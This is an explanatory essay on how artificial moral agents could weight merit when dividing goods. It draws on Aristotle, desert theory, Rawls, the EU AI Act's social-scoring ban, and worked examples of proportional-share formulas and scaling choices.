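# Predefined and Learned Merit Weights in Artificial Moral Agents

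## What merit is and where the design question comes from

An artificial moral agent is a machine whose choices affect people and which its makers have built to take moral considerations into account. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Such a machine might have to decide who gets a scholarship, a larger bonus or the last place on a course. These are questions of distributive justice, the study of fair sharing, and one of its oldest ideas is that shares should follow merit. Merit here means any feature of a person that people take to justify a larger or smaller share of a good. A machine that divides goods by merit therefore needs a merit weighting, which is a list of the features that count and a number for how much each one counts. Designers can fix the weighting before anyone uses the machine, or build the machine to keep learning it while in use.

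A cooperative with two members, Ana and Ben, has a surplus of 9,000 euros and lets a program divide it. Ana worked twice as many hours as Ben, and Ben put in twice as much money as Ana. Ana should get 6,000 euros and Ben 3,000 if only hours count, and the reverse if only money counts. An even split also rests on a view of what counts, namely that only membership does. More data about Ana and Ben will not settle which standard is right, so somebody has to supply one, or at least a way of finding one.

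### Aristotle on shares and merit

The structure of this problem goes back to Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle separates justice as lawfulness from justice as fairness, then divides fairness into two kinds. Corrective justice puts right the dealings between individuals, from sales and loans to theft and assault. Distributive justice governs how a community divides honour, money and other things among its members.

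For Aristotle, a just distribution involves at least four terms: two persons and two things for them to receive. The distribution is just when the ratio between the things matches the ratio between the persons. If hours are the standard and Ana worked twice as many as Ben, she should be paid twice as much. Aristotle means this equality of ratios when he speaks of equality in distribution, and it can require very unequal shares. He writes that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The scheme covers burdens as well as benefits, because he counts the lesser of two evils as a good.

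According to Aristotle, everyone agrees that a just distribution follows merit, but they disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy identify it with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. Keyt (1985), in *Distributive Justice in Aristotle's Ethics and Politics*, restates this in modern notation, with worth as a variable in Aristotle's rule. The rule yields a distribution only once someone replaces the variable with something specific, such as wealth or virtue. Each replacement produces a rival conception of the same concept of distributive justice.

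Equal division turns out to be one of these conceptions. In a Greek democracy no free man counted as freer than another, so the rule that gives an oligarch a larger share gives democrats equal shares. Wealth, birth and virtue all come in degrees and free status does not, as Knoll (2016), in *The Meaning of Distributive Justice for Aristotle's Theory of Constitutions*, points out. (Aristotle is not tidy about this. Knoll also notes that in the *Politics* he describes democratic justice as equality by number and contrasts it with distribution by worth.)

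Aristotle thought that some standards of merit were better than others. In the *Politics* he accuses democrats and oligarchs of the same mistake. Democrats infer from citizens' equal freedom that they are equal in everything, and oligarchs infer from unequal property that people are unequal in everything. Aristotle argues that the right standard depends on the purpose of the association. In an example that Keyt discusses, the better flute should go to the better player, even if somebody else is better born and better looking, because birth and looks add nothing to the music. If a city existed to enrich its members, wealth would be the right standard. Aristotle thought that a city exists for the sake of a good life, so he favoured virtue. Keyt raises several objections to this argument, and the most awkward is that Aristotle knew of no actual city that fitted his definition. Ana and Ben would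 face a similar difficulty. Whether hours or money should count depends on whether their cooperative is more like a workplace or an investment, and they may well disagree about that too.

### Merit and desert

English translators usually render the Greek word *axia* as "merit" and occasionally as "worth". "Desert" is another possible translation, but it can mislead in some contexts, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*. A claim of desert has three parts: a subject, some treatment that the subject ought to receive, and a fact about the subject that makes the treatment fitting. Philosophers call that fact the desert base, and effort and performance are the usual examples. Many philosophers also tie desert to responsibility, though there are disputed cases, such as the victim of a tornado who seems to deserve help. Merit is broader because any quality can ground it.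 A man can merit admiration for his natural good looks without deserving it. Noble birth, the oligarch's standard, is also merit of this kind, since it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for it. Entitlement differs from both merit and desert. A son may be entitled to an inheritance that he did nothing to deserve, and a program that carries out a will does not need to assess his merit.

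The gap between merit and desert matters in practice when designing a machine, because a merit weighting can include anything a designer can record, and a family name is as easy to record as hours worked. Anyone who wants the machine to reward only what people deserve has to exclude everything else deliberately.

Even then, the weights still have to be found. The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Boylan about two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is already 80 percent complete and finishes it. The other starts from nothing and completes only 80 percent. On a common view, the first deserves the credit, although he did far less of the work. Suppose the puzzles are the same size and a machine must divide a prize between the two men. If it counts only finished puzzles, the first man gets everything. If it counts only how much each man completed himself,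 the first gets a fifth. Effort and performance are both respectable desert bases, but the machine still needs to know how much weight to give each.

### Berberich and Diepold's proposal

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) suggested building Aristotle's notion of merit into a machine as a set of weights. Their larger aim was to show that virtue ethics suits machines that learn. Virtue ethics puts the agent's character before rules and consequences, and Aristotle held that good character grows through practice. Berberich and Diepold see a parallel in machine learning, where a program gets better at a task through experience. They are especially interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical measure of success, called the reward function. They think part of that function could come from observing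 people of outstanding character. They then go through the virtues, from practical wisdom to friendship, and ask what form each would take in a machine.

The paper discusses merit under justice. It reports that Aristotle wanted distribution to follow merit and that people define merit differently, then proposes to implement merit as "a weighting of features", either "predefined during development" or "learned during operation, e.g. according to cultural preferences". It describes the mechanism only in that sentence, and the next recommends low merit for the machine itself and high merit for its owners. The paper does not list the features or give a formula, and it does not say what the machine would have to observe to learn a culture's preferences.

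Berberich and Diepold say early on that they will discuss the structure of a machine's morality and leave the particular values aside, which explains why they do not list features. But the choice between fixed and learned weights is structural, and they do not make it either.

They also seem to have committed themselves on this choice already. A few pages earlier, they maintain that practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for, cannot be preprogrammed and has to come from machine learning. On this view, morality does not fit into general laws written in advance. Weights fixed during development look a good deal like such a law. In discussing temperance, they add that a machine should always be uncertain about its reward function so that it does not try to game it. A machine that treats its merit weights as settled lacks that uncertainty about merit.

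The conflict can be softened. Berberich and Diepold want engineers first to build a system with an innate capacity to form dispositions and then to place it in an environment where it can acquire the right ones. Fixed merit weights might belong to the first step. Or setting the weights might be easy, with practical wisdom needed to recognise when a situation calls for a division by merit. They do not discuss either reading. Aristotle is also less strict than they suggest. They report him as holding that practical wisdom cannot be taught, but in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that intellectual virtue, which includes practical wisdom, usually grows through teaching and so needs experience and time. An agent that needs both instruction and experience is a reasonable model for a machine that starts with some weights and learns the rest.

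### How closely the proposal follows Aristotle

The central claim is sound, since Aristotle does say that shares should follow merit and that people disagree about what merit is. Several details are inaccurate, and some of them matter for a designer.

Berberich and Diepold list free status, wealth and noble birth as the competing standards of merit but leave out excellence. Their phrase for the democratic standard, "the status of freeman", also appears in W. D. Ross's translation, revised by J. O. Urmson, which Lee reproduces in *Aristotle on Distributive Justice*. In that translation, the same sentence ends with the supporters of aristocracy, who identify merit with excellence. The omission is odd for advocates of virtue ethics, since Knoll takes excellence to be Aristotle's own standard.

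Berberich and Diepold also write that for Aristotle only public goods are to be divided equally, and that equality does not apply to private goods. Read literally, both claims are wrong. In the chapter of Book 5 on corrective justice, Aristotle says that common possessions are always distributed in proportion, which means equal shares only where merit is equal. He also says that private dealings have their own kind of equality, which he calls arithmetical. If a good man defrauds a bad one, or the reverse, the judge ignores their characters, treats them as equals and takes back the gain. The first claim can be read more charitably, since "equally" may mean equality of ratios, and Berberich and Diepold do go straight on to merit. The second is harder to defend, because they themselves discuss equality in transactions a few lines later.

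"Public" is not quite the right word either, because one of Aristotle's examples of a common good is the fund of a business partnership, which the partners should divide in proportion to what each put in. Ben argues roughly the same thing. Keyt and Knoll both stress that Aristotle's main concern in distributive justice was political office, so the partnership example is useful support for applying the theory to bonuses and surpluses.

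Weighting several features together moves further from Aristotle's text, in which each party to the dispute puts forward its own standard and he does not add the standards together. In the *Politics* he considers and rejects the idea that superiority in any good whatever might justify a larger share of office. As Keyt reconstructs one of the arguments, if every attribute counted, we would have to be able to weigh one man's height against another man's virtue, and a good height would then be worth some fraction of virtue. Aristotle found this absurd. The argument rules out an open-ended list, but it does not obviously rule out a short list of features that all contribute to the same task. In Keyt's version of the flute example, the flute maker and the flute player both share in the profits of the performance, though perhaps not equally. The example gives no way to find the weights that would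 determine their shares.

Learning merit "according to cultural preferences" has the least support in Aristotle. He records that people disagree about merit and then argues about who is right. Keyt places him between Plato, who held that standards are transcendent, and Protagoras, who held that whatever seems just to a city is just for that city as long as it thinks so. A machine that adopts local opinion about merit with no further check implements Protagoras's view. That view may be defensible, but Aristotle does not provide the argument it needs.

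### Where the weights come from and when they stop changing

Berberich and Diepold's sentence conflates two questions. The first is whether the weights come from the designers or from some wider population. The second is whether the weights stop changing before anyone uses the machine or never stop. The answers can combine in four ways, though the wording makes it easy to assume that designers go with fixed weights and populations with changing ones. "Predefined during development" suggests engineers writing down numbers, and "learned during operation" comes with the example of a culture's preferences.

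| | Fixed before use | Revised during use |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers supply the weights** | A software firm writes a bonus formula into a payroll program and sells it. | Engineers correct some of the program's decisions every week, and the program adjusts its weights to match. |
| **A population supplies the weights** | A council asks residents who should have priority for garden plots and builds the average answer into its program. | A food-sharing program keeps re-estimating its weights from the divisions that its users accept or refuse. |

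As the terms are used here, the first column lists predefined weights and the second lists weights learned during operation. The council's weights count as predefined even though they came from its residents.

Considering the source and timing of the weights separately helps to sort out complaints. If Ana objects that a programmer she has never met decided what her work is worth, she is objecting to the source, and a survey of the members might resolve her complaint without any learning during use. If she objects that the weights were set when the cooperative did different work, she is objecting to the timing, and changing who sets the weights will not help unless someone also revisits them. The categories are not sharply divided. A firm that refits its weights once a year falls between the columns, and designers who survey a population still decide whom to ask and how to word the questions.

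People who work on machine ethics, the study of how machines should take moral considerations into account, often use a different set of terms. In a top-down approach, engineers write moral principles into the software and the program derives from them what to do in a given case. A bottom-up approach has the program learn from examples or feedback, which spares the engineers the job of stating the principles but makes the results harder to predict and to explain. Hybrid approaches start from a framework of values that people have laid down and let learning adapt it to the circumstances. Berberich and Diepold describe machine learning as bottom-up and arrive at a hybrid once they ask where the reward function comes from. Their answer combines the reactions of other people, the machine's reflection on its own past actions, and the observation of moral exemplars. (In their passage on moral attention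 they borrow the terms from computer vision, where the usage is nearly the reverse: adding up weighted features is "bottom-up" and learning from human data is "top-down".)

These labels describe how a machine gets its moral standards but give little indication of when those standards stop changing. The council's program got its weights bottom-up, from the residents, and those weights then stayed fixed. Most learned merit weightings will be hybrids, because the designers usually choose the features and leave only the weights to be learned. If Ana and Ben's program keeps no record of who trained the new members, it cannot learn to give that work any weight, however long it runs.

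## Which features of a person may count as merit

A merit weighting requires a list of features to weigh. Designers who set the weights themselves must write this list first. A program that learns its weights is also limited to a list, because it can only weigh features that appear in its data. If the data include free text or video, the program may pick up features that nobody listed, which makes its list longer and harder to inspect, but still limited to what the data contain.

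A missing feature can also distort the weights on the features that are included. Suppose the members of Ana and Ben's cooperative like to reward whoever trains newcomers, but the program records only years of membership, not training. If long-standing members do most of the training, the program can match the members' decisions fairly well by putting weight on years of membership. It will then reward a veteran who has never trained anybody, and more data of the same kind will make its estimate of that weight more precise without correcting the mistake.

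### Contribution, effort and sacrifice

Philosophers usually propose three desert bases for dividing the gains when people produce something together. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, list them as a person's contribution to the production, their effort, and the costs or sacrifices they bore. They add that someone still has to specify what counts as each of these in a given case, and then measure it.

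Ben's money is clearly a contribution, and it is also a sacrifice if he went without something to provide it, but it is hardly an effort. Ana's hours look like effort, but they are a contribution only to the extent that they produced something. A quick worker can contribute more than a slow one while trying less hard. A designer who adds an "hours" column therefore still has to decide which desert base the program will reward.

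People may all agree that an employee deserves a raise and still disagree about why. In *Desert*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employee who works hard, gets a lot done, is loyal, and needs more money because of health problems in the family. A program that learns only from the decision to give this employee a raise can't determine which of the four features justified it, because any of them would explain it. The program would also need examples of decisions about employees who are loyal but unproductive, or productive but comfortably off, and a small firm may never make such decisions.

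### Two tests for a desert base

Kuppler and colleagues describe two conditions that a desert base might have to meet. The valuation condition requires that we can judge the feature good or bad, which rules out an employee number or a month of birth. The responsibility condition requires that the person is responsible for having the feature, which rules out noble birth and height.

Philosophers disagree much more about responsibility than about valuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia collects counterexamples to the responsibility condition: diners poisoned by a restaurant deserve compensation, an insulted person deserves an apology, and a sick child deserves care, although none of them is responsible for what happened. In all three cases, the person deserves a remedy for something bad. A defender of the condition could therefore limit it to rewards, and it would still apply to bonuses and scholarships.

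Some philosophers add that people can deserve something for a feature only once they have it. A program that awards scholarships based on predicted exam results, however, rewards applicants for something they have not done and may never do. Its designers could answer that the awards are based on applicants' present ability and that the prediction is only evidence of it, but then they should check that the prediction tracks ability and not, say, the reputation of the applicant's school.

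A reward is not deserved just because giving it has good consequences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man threatens to kill hostages unless he gets half an hour of television time. Giving in might be the best thing to do, but he does not deserve the airtime. A much milder version of this problem occurs in offices, where a firm may be wise to pay more to an employee who has another job offer. A weight on "likely to leave" rewards bargaining power, which it would be misleading to call merit.

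### The flute argument

A feature can pass both tests and still be the wrong basis for distributing a particular good. Courage is admirable, and brave people may be responsible for their courage, but that is no reason to give them better flutes.

The flute example comes from Book 3, chapter 12 of the *Politics*, where Aristotle is arguing about political office. He imagines a man who plays best but is far inferior to the other players in birth and beauty. Aristotle holds that this man should still get the best flute, even if birth and beauty are greater goods than flute-playing and the others surpass him in these by more than he surpasses them in playing. His reason is that wealth and birth do not improve a person's playing.

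These extra assumptions matter to anyone who wants to express the argument in weights. Suppose a program gives playing a weight of 0.9 and birth a weight of 0.1. One musician scores 6 for playing and 1 for birth, for a total of 5.5. Another scores 5 for playing and 20 for birth, for a total of 6.5, and gets the flute. Birth decides the outcome despite its small weight. Aristotle's conclusion requires that weight to be exactly zero. Learning rarely produces a zero weight on its own, because slight snobbery in the examples, or chance, usually leaves birth with some weight. Designers who accept the argument should therefore remove irrelevant features before learning starts.

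More than one feature can be relevant. Aristotle says that claims to political office must rest on the things that make up a state. Free birth and wealth qualify because a state needs free men and taxpayers, and justice and courage qualify because a state cannot be good without them. He accepts that the nobly born have a reasonable claim too. Most modern readers would reject that claim, but they can still accept his test and disagree only about what a state needs. Designers could also survey the public about which features are relevant, though the answers may differ between countries.

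### Rawls's objection

The most influential attack on desert is in *A Theory of Justice*, by the philosopher John Rawls (1999). Rawls imagines a society that has removed the advantages of class, so that people with the same talents and motivation have the same prospects. Income there would still depend on talent. Nobody earned their place in what he calls the natural lottery, so he considers its outcome "arbitrary from a moral perspective". He sees no more reason to let natural talent determine people's incomes than to let social fortune determine them. He also doubts that effort is any different, because even the willingness to try depends on fortunate family and social circumstances.

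If he is right, a strict responsibility condition rules out contribution, which depends partly on talent, and puts effort in doubt as well. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that, in practice, it becomes difficult to find a reasonable desert base when we cannot separate luck from the other things behind it. Payroll records, for example, do not show how much of Ana's output comes from talent.

Defenders of desert reply that the condition is too strict. Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, argues that if we had to deserve everything that put us in a position to act, the possibility of deserving anything would have ended with the big bang, since every effort has causes that the person making it did not choose. In the 2002 version, Schmidtz describes it as the common view that people can deserve things for excelling even when their excellence comes partly from natural gifts. Robert Nozick argued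 in the 1970s that crediting everything noteworthy about people to outside factors is an odd way to defend their dignity as autonomous beings.

Two other accounts of desert also leave room for talent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Miller held in *Social Justice* (1976) that a feature can be a desert base only if we could have an attitude such as admiration, approval or gratitude towards someone because of it. We admire a violinist without first asking how much of the skill was inborn, so talent can count on this account. George Sher suggested in a 1987 book that different desert claims rest on different values. A high grade, for example, might respect the value of academic achievement, which an achievement can have whatever caused it.

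Both accounts have gaps. The encyclopedia discusses the proposal, probably not Miller's own, that whatever others admire in people makes them deserving. But a terrorist gang may admire a member for bombing a school, and he does not deserve admiration for that. Counting only fitting admiration would exclude this case, but "fitting" comes close to meaning "deserved", so the explanation would be circular. This is a difficulty for a machine that learns merit by observing whom people admire. Sher's approach still needs an account of which value matters for which reward.

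Rawls shows that a merit formula that gives weight to output, and probably also one that gives weight to effort, rewards people partly for their luck, but he doesn't show how a cooperative should divide its surplus. His subject is the basic structure of society, where he holds that inequalities are just only if they improve the position of the worst off. He also warns that his remarks about luck are not an argument for that principle. And he allows people legitimate expectations, so if the cooperative promised to pay by the hour, Ana can claim her money without showing that she deserves it.

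The defenders establish that being responsible for something cannot require being responsible for all its causes. They do not show how much luck is acceptable, or that any particular feature should have weight. There are many positions between the two sides. One is luck egalitarianism, which Knight describes in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*. It holds that inequalities are justified if they reflect differences in how people exercised responsibility. A program based on this view would try to pay Ana for the extra hours she chose to work but not for being naturally quick. Its designers would need a way to tell the two apart.

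### Merit and need

Need could count as merit under the broad definition, because people often take it to justify a larger share. Some philosophers would say that a sick child deserves care because she needs it. Kuppler and colleagues distinguish desert from need, and a designer has good reasons to do the same.

A claim of merit is based on something about a person that is worth rewarding, while a claim of need is based on something the person lacks. On the sufficiency principle, as Kuppler and colleagues explain it, people need a resource if they would fall below some minimum without it. Their claim ends once they reach the minimum and does not depend on how much others have. Ana's claim, which is based on the hours she worked, has no such ceiling, and her share depends on how many hours Ben worked. She has also still done the work after she is paid, whereas Ben's need is gone once it is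 met.

In practice, scoring systems mix merit and need because an institution often has several aims but one budget, and must produce a single ranking. A scholarship fund might give up to 70 points for marks and up to 30 for low family income. An applicant with full marks and rich parents gets 70. An applicant with 40 points for marks and 28 for low income gets 68 and ranks lower. The fund has decided how much low income counts relative to marks, perhaps without meaning to.

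Mixing merit with need can even make it unclear whether a feature should raise or lower a person's score. Kuppler and colleagues use the example of an employment agency with limited places on support programmes. The agency could favour jobseekers who have contributed most to public welfare, those whose resources fall below a threshold, or those in the greatest hardship. If it scores people using their predicted risk of staying unemployed, a high risk should raise the score when the aim is to help those who will struggle most, but lower it when the aim is to reward those likely to make good use of a place.

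One alternative is to meet needs before dividing anything by merit. If Ben is 1,000 euros short of his rent, the cooperative could give him that sum first and divide the other 8,000 by hours. Ana would then get about 5,333 euros and Ben about 3,667 in total. Someone must still choose the minimum, and critics of the sufficiency principle object that any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Hours as a measure of effort

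Even when a feature is well chosen, the machine can only apply its rule to an estimate of it. Kuppler and colleagues distinguish this estimate from the attribute that justifies a person's share. For example, hours logged are an easy stand-in for effort, but they are misleading when people have different duties outside work.

Suppose Ana logs 40 hours a week at the cooperative and Ben logs 20. Each has 60 hours a week left after sleep, meals and chores, but Ben spends 30 of his looking after his father, so he has only 30 available for the cooperative. If effort means the fraction of available time that a person gives, both have given two thirds, and each should get 4,500 euros. A program that uses logged hours as a proxy for effort pays Ana 6,000 euros and Ben 3,000, which shifts 1,500 euros from Ben to Ana.

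The program records Ben's hours correctly but wrongly treats them as a measure of his effort, an error that will disadvantage carers every time. Kuppler and colleagues argue that everybody should have the same probability of the machine determining their share without error. The program fails that standard, and more accurate timekeeping would not fix it.

Ana might object that the cooperative owes rewards for work done for the cooperative, and that she should not lose out because of Ben's family duties. If contribution is the desert base, she has a point, and logged hours may be a tolerable measure. If the aim is to correct for luck, much depends on whether Ben had a choice. Luck egalitarians usually leave people with the results of gambles they took deliberately. Kuppler and colleagues mention a proposed exception for socially beneficial choices, such as staying home to look after a child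 and losing earnings. Caring for a parent looks similar.

The fraction of available time also has faults. It counts an hour of dawdling as highly as an hour of heavy lifting, and it gives a perfect score to someone who has one free hour and spends it at the cooperative. It also misses less visible differences in circumstances. *Effort as Responsibility* notes that injustice affects which opportunities people think are open to them, making it hard to compare the achievements of very disadvantaged people with those of people who had plenty of support.

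Learning would correct the proxy only if the program had some record of care duties. Without one, it could respond to members' sympathy for Ben by lowering the weight on hours, but that would equally help a member who works 20 hours and has the rest of the week free.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

In the European Union, the choice of features also has a legal limit. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans certain kinds of social scoring by public bodies and private firms alike. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Scoring of this kind becomes unlawful when the score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two conditions:

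- the treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from;
- the treatment is unjustified, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour or its gravity.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* illustrate both rules. An employment agency breaks the rule on unrelated contexts if it decides who gets state support partly by marital status, chronic illness or addiction. A municipality breaks the rule on proportion if it withdraws benefits from residents whom a program rates as untrustworthy for reasons such as too little volunteering or late library books. Volunteering would pass both philosophical tests for a desert base, since it is good and people are usually responsible for doing it, but it is still unlawful to punish people this heavily for doing too little.

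According to the European Commission, the ban may cover even a machine that only gives awards or preferential treatment, because favouring some people means treating others less favourably. A system with a human reviewer may still fall under the ban if the AI's score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision.

The ban still allows a lot of merit scoring. The Commission accepts lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, including employee evaluations, if the data come from a related context and any unfavorable treatment is justified and proportionate. An online shop may offer faster returns to customers with a strong purchase history, as long as everyone else keeps the standard process. Ana and Ben's program would probably be lawful if it used only their hours and money, but probably not if it cut Ben's share because of his social media posts. The ban doesn't specify how much weight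 hours should have relative to money.

The Commission's position partly overlaps with the flute argument, since it objects to data with no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. But the rule on unrelated contexts concerns where the data came from. A cooperative's own membership file might record who is related to the founder. A weight on that relationship could be ruled out only as unjustified, because the data would not come from an unrelated context.

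The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and its enforcement provisions since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports no enforcement action over social scoring up to the time of writing. The amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material to Article 5 but left the wording on social scoring unchanged. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

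The choice between predefined and learned weights may affect whether the ban applies. According to recital 12 of the Act, the definition of an AI system should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A payroll formula with hand-written weights may therefore fall outside the ban, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply. A program that learns its weights is much more likely to count as AI. The European Commission expects the provider and user of such a program to show, if the authorities check it, which data it uses and that those data belong to the right context. This is harder when the system finds its own features. Even a well-meant correction for Ben's care duties would bring family information into a decision about pay, and the cooperative would have to explain to Ana why that information belongs there.

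## How a merit weighting is turned into shares

Once a machine has a list of features and a weight for each, it can work out shares in two steps. It first combines each person's features into a single number, their merit:

mᵢ = Σₖ wₖxᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is person i's score on feature k, and wₖ is the weight of that feature. The machine multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. It then divides each person's merit by everybody's merit put together:

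sᵢ = mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ

The result, sᵢ, is the fraction of the good that person i receives. The second formula is the proportional rule, Aristotle's equality of ratios in modern notation.

Economists study the same proportional rule in claims problems, where a sum is too small to pay everyone who has a claim on it, as when a bankrupt firm owes its creditors. According to *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023), people use this rule more than any other in practice. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, defends the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires the proportionate satisfaction of claims. The rule is less common in machine ethics. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and found none that implemented the general principle of proportional shares, and one that implemented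 a version based on effort.

The rule lets the machine explain its decision to Ana without showing her Ben's records, because she needs only her own merit and the total to check her share. Ana and Ben also cannot increase their combined share by pretending that he worked some of her hours, because their combined merit stays the same.

### Food for three people

Suppose Ana and Ben's cooperative takes in a third member, Chloe, and a machine has to divide 100 kg of food among the three. It records hours worked, the number of people each member has to feed, and votes from ten neighbours as a measure of standing in the community. The table gives each person's record, with their portion of each feature's total in brackets.

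| | Work (hours) | Need (people to feed) | Standing (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 60 (0.6) | 1 (0.2) | 1 (0.1) |
| **Ben** | 30 (0.3) | 1 (0.2) | 7 (0.7) |
| **Chloe** | 10 (0.1) | 3 (0.6) | 2 (0.2) |

Need is on the list because real scoring systems often include it, despite the reasons for keeping it apart from merit.

With weights of 0.7 for work, 0.2 for need and 0.1 for standing, Ana's merit is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.47. Ben's is 0.32 and Chloe's is 0.21. The three merits add up to 1, so they are already the shares. Two other weightings give very different results:

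| Weights (work, need, standing) | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 47 kg | 32 kg | 21 kg |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 27 kg | 27 kg | 46 kg |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 22 kg | 52 kg | 26 kg |

Each weighting favours a different person, although the facts about the three of them are the same throughout.

When the scores are portions of a total, as here, each weight sets how much is divided according to its feature. The first weighting in effect divides 70 kg according to work, 20 kg according to need and 10 kg according to standing. Ana gets 42 kg for work, 4 kg for need and 1 kg for standing. Moving 0.1 of weight from work to need takes 4 kg from Ana and 1 kg from Ben and gives 5 kg to Chloe.

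### Scales

The calculation used portions of a total, but a programmer could just as well have entered the raw numbers, which would change what the weights mean. The next table keeps the weights at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and changes only how the program records the features.

| Scores that the program uses | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portions of each total | 47 kg | 32 kg | 21 kg |
| Raw numbers, with work in hours | 59 kg | 30 kg | 11 kg |
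| Raw numbers, with work in 40-hour weeks | 36 kg | 38 kg | 26 kg |
| Each feature stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 54 kg | 29 kg | 17 kg |

When work is measured in hours, the work scores are so much larger than the other scores that they almost entirely determine the shares. In 40-hour weeks, Ana's 60 hours become 1.5, which is small next to Ben's seven votes, so Ben gets the larger share. Switching from hours to weeks reduces Ana's share by 23 kg, even though the choice of unit does not seem like a moral decision.

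The last row uses min-max normalisation, a common method. It subtracts the lowest score on a feature from everyone's score and divides by the gap between highest and lowest, so the best person gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This removes the units but can make a trivial difference decisive. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a buyer choosing among three cars that cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars, with a weight of 0.7 on price. Because the method stretches these prices to fill the whole scale, the cheapest car wins, although it is the worst or joint worst in fuel economy, performance and style.

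One remedy is to shrink a feature's weight when the candidates hardly differ on it, which in Monat's example would cut the weight of price from 0.7 to about 0.18. But Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that when people state directly how important a feature is, their weights do not respond to its range. Two more elaborate methods of asking did better but still fell short of the correct adjustment. Monat prefers to fix the ends of the scale in advance, at the best and worst values the decision-maker can reasonably imagine. The cooperative could let 0 mean no hours and 1 mean the most hours anyone might work in a month.

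Fixed scales also prevent a newcomer from changing how existing members compare with each other, which can happen when merits are measured as portions of a total. If a fourth person, Dan, joins with 90 votes, no hours and nobody to feed, Ana's portion of the standing falls to 0.01 and Ben's to 0.07. Under the first weighting, Ana goes from getting about 1.5 times as much as Ben to about 1.8 times as much, although neither of them has done anything different.

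### Zero, negative merit and adding up

Kuppler and colleagues point out that dividing by desert requires a measure that can be compared between people and is on a cardinal scale, where the size of a difference is meaningful. The proportional rule also requires zero to mean none of the thing measured, because ratios make no sense otherwise. If the neighbours had scored standing on a scale that starts at 10, the scores of 1, 7 and 2 would be 11, 17 and 12. The differences would be the same, but Ben's portion of the standing would drop from 70 percent to 42.5 percent.

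Merit cannot be negative either. Suppose the program subtracts points for missed shifts and ends up with merits of 5, 3 and −2. The formula then gives Ana 83 kg and Ben 50 kg, and Chloe would have to supply the extra 33 kg. Setting her merit to zero avoids this, but it treats her the same as someone who did nothing. Standardising the scores also fails, because it subtracts the average from each one. The merits then add up to zero, and the formula cannot divide by a total of zero. The total is also zero if nobody has any merit, so designers need a default for that case, such as equal shares.

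Philosophers have encountered similar problems. In *The Ratio View*, Kagan (2012) examines the idea that two people's levels of well-being should stand in the same ratio as what they deserve. He describes this as the most widely accepted principle for comparing deserts, then discusses its problems, including those involving absolute zero.

Adding the features up is also a moral choice, because it lets a large amount of one make up for a lack of another at a fixed rate. Under the first weighting, doing 10 percent of all the work earns 7 kg, as much as having 35 percent of all the need. A sum also can't express conditions such as "hours count only if the work was good enough". To apply that condition, the program could multiply hours by a quality score before applying the weight, or exclude people whose work falls below a minimum standard.

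### Stated weights and actual influence

Even with sensible scales, a weight may be a poor guide to how much a feature affects the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. They measure a feature's influence by how much of the variation in final scores it accounts for. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each, publications account for 78 percent of the variation, and teaching and administration for less than 2 percent each. If the dean standardises the scores so that all three vary equally, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two accounts for 66 percent and publications for 23 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because they overlap.

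Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the features' influence, and in most cases no change of weights could have produced the stated importance, because the features were too strongly correlated. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) gives an algebraic method for making each standardised feature's contribution to the variation equal its intended weight.

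A designer may sometimes have reason not to want this. If teaching and administration both reflect the same conscientiousness, the dean is counting it twice and has reason to correct for that, but if they are separate merits that happen to occur in the same people, those people have earned credit for both. When a machine divides a good by the proportional rule, a criterion can also affect the shares even if everyone scores the same on it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had equally many people to feed, need would explain none of the difference between their shares, but the machine would split the 20 kg in the need pot equally, which would pull their shares closer together.

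### Weighted Nash welfare

A machine can also reach a division by comparing all the possible ones. Weighted Nash welfare gives each possible division a score by multiplying together everyone's utility, a number for how much good their share does them, after raising it to the power of their merit:

Πᵢ uᵢ^(mᵢ)

The machine picks the division with the highest score. The unweighted product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) credits the weighted version, in which the weights represent bargaining power, to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972 and Kalai in 1977. A designer who puts merit in the exponent is using the formula for a different purpose, and should check that the weights don't in fact measure bargaining power.

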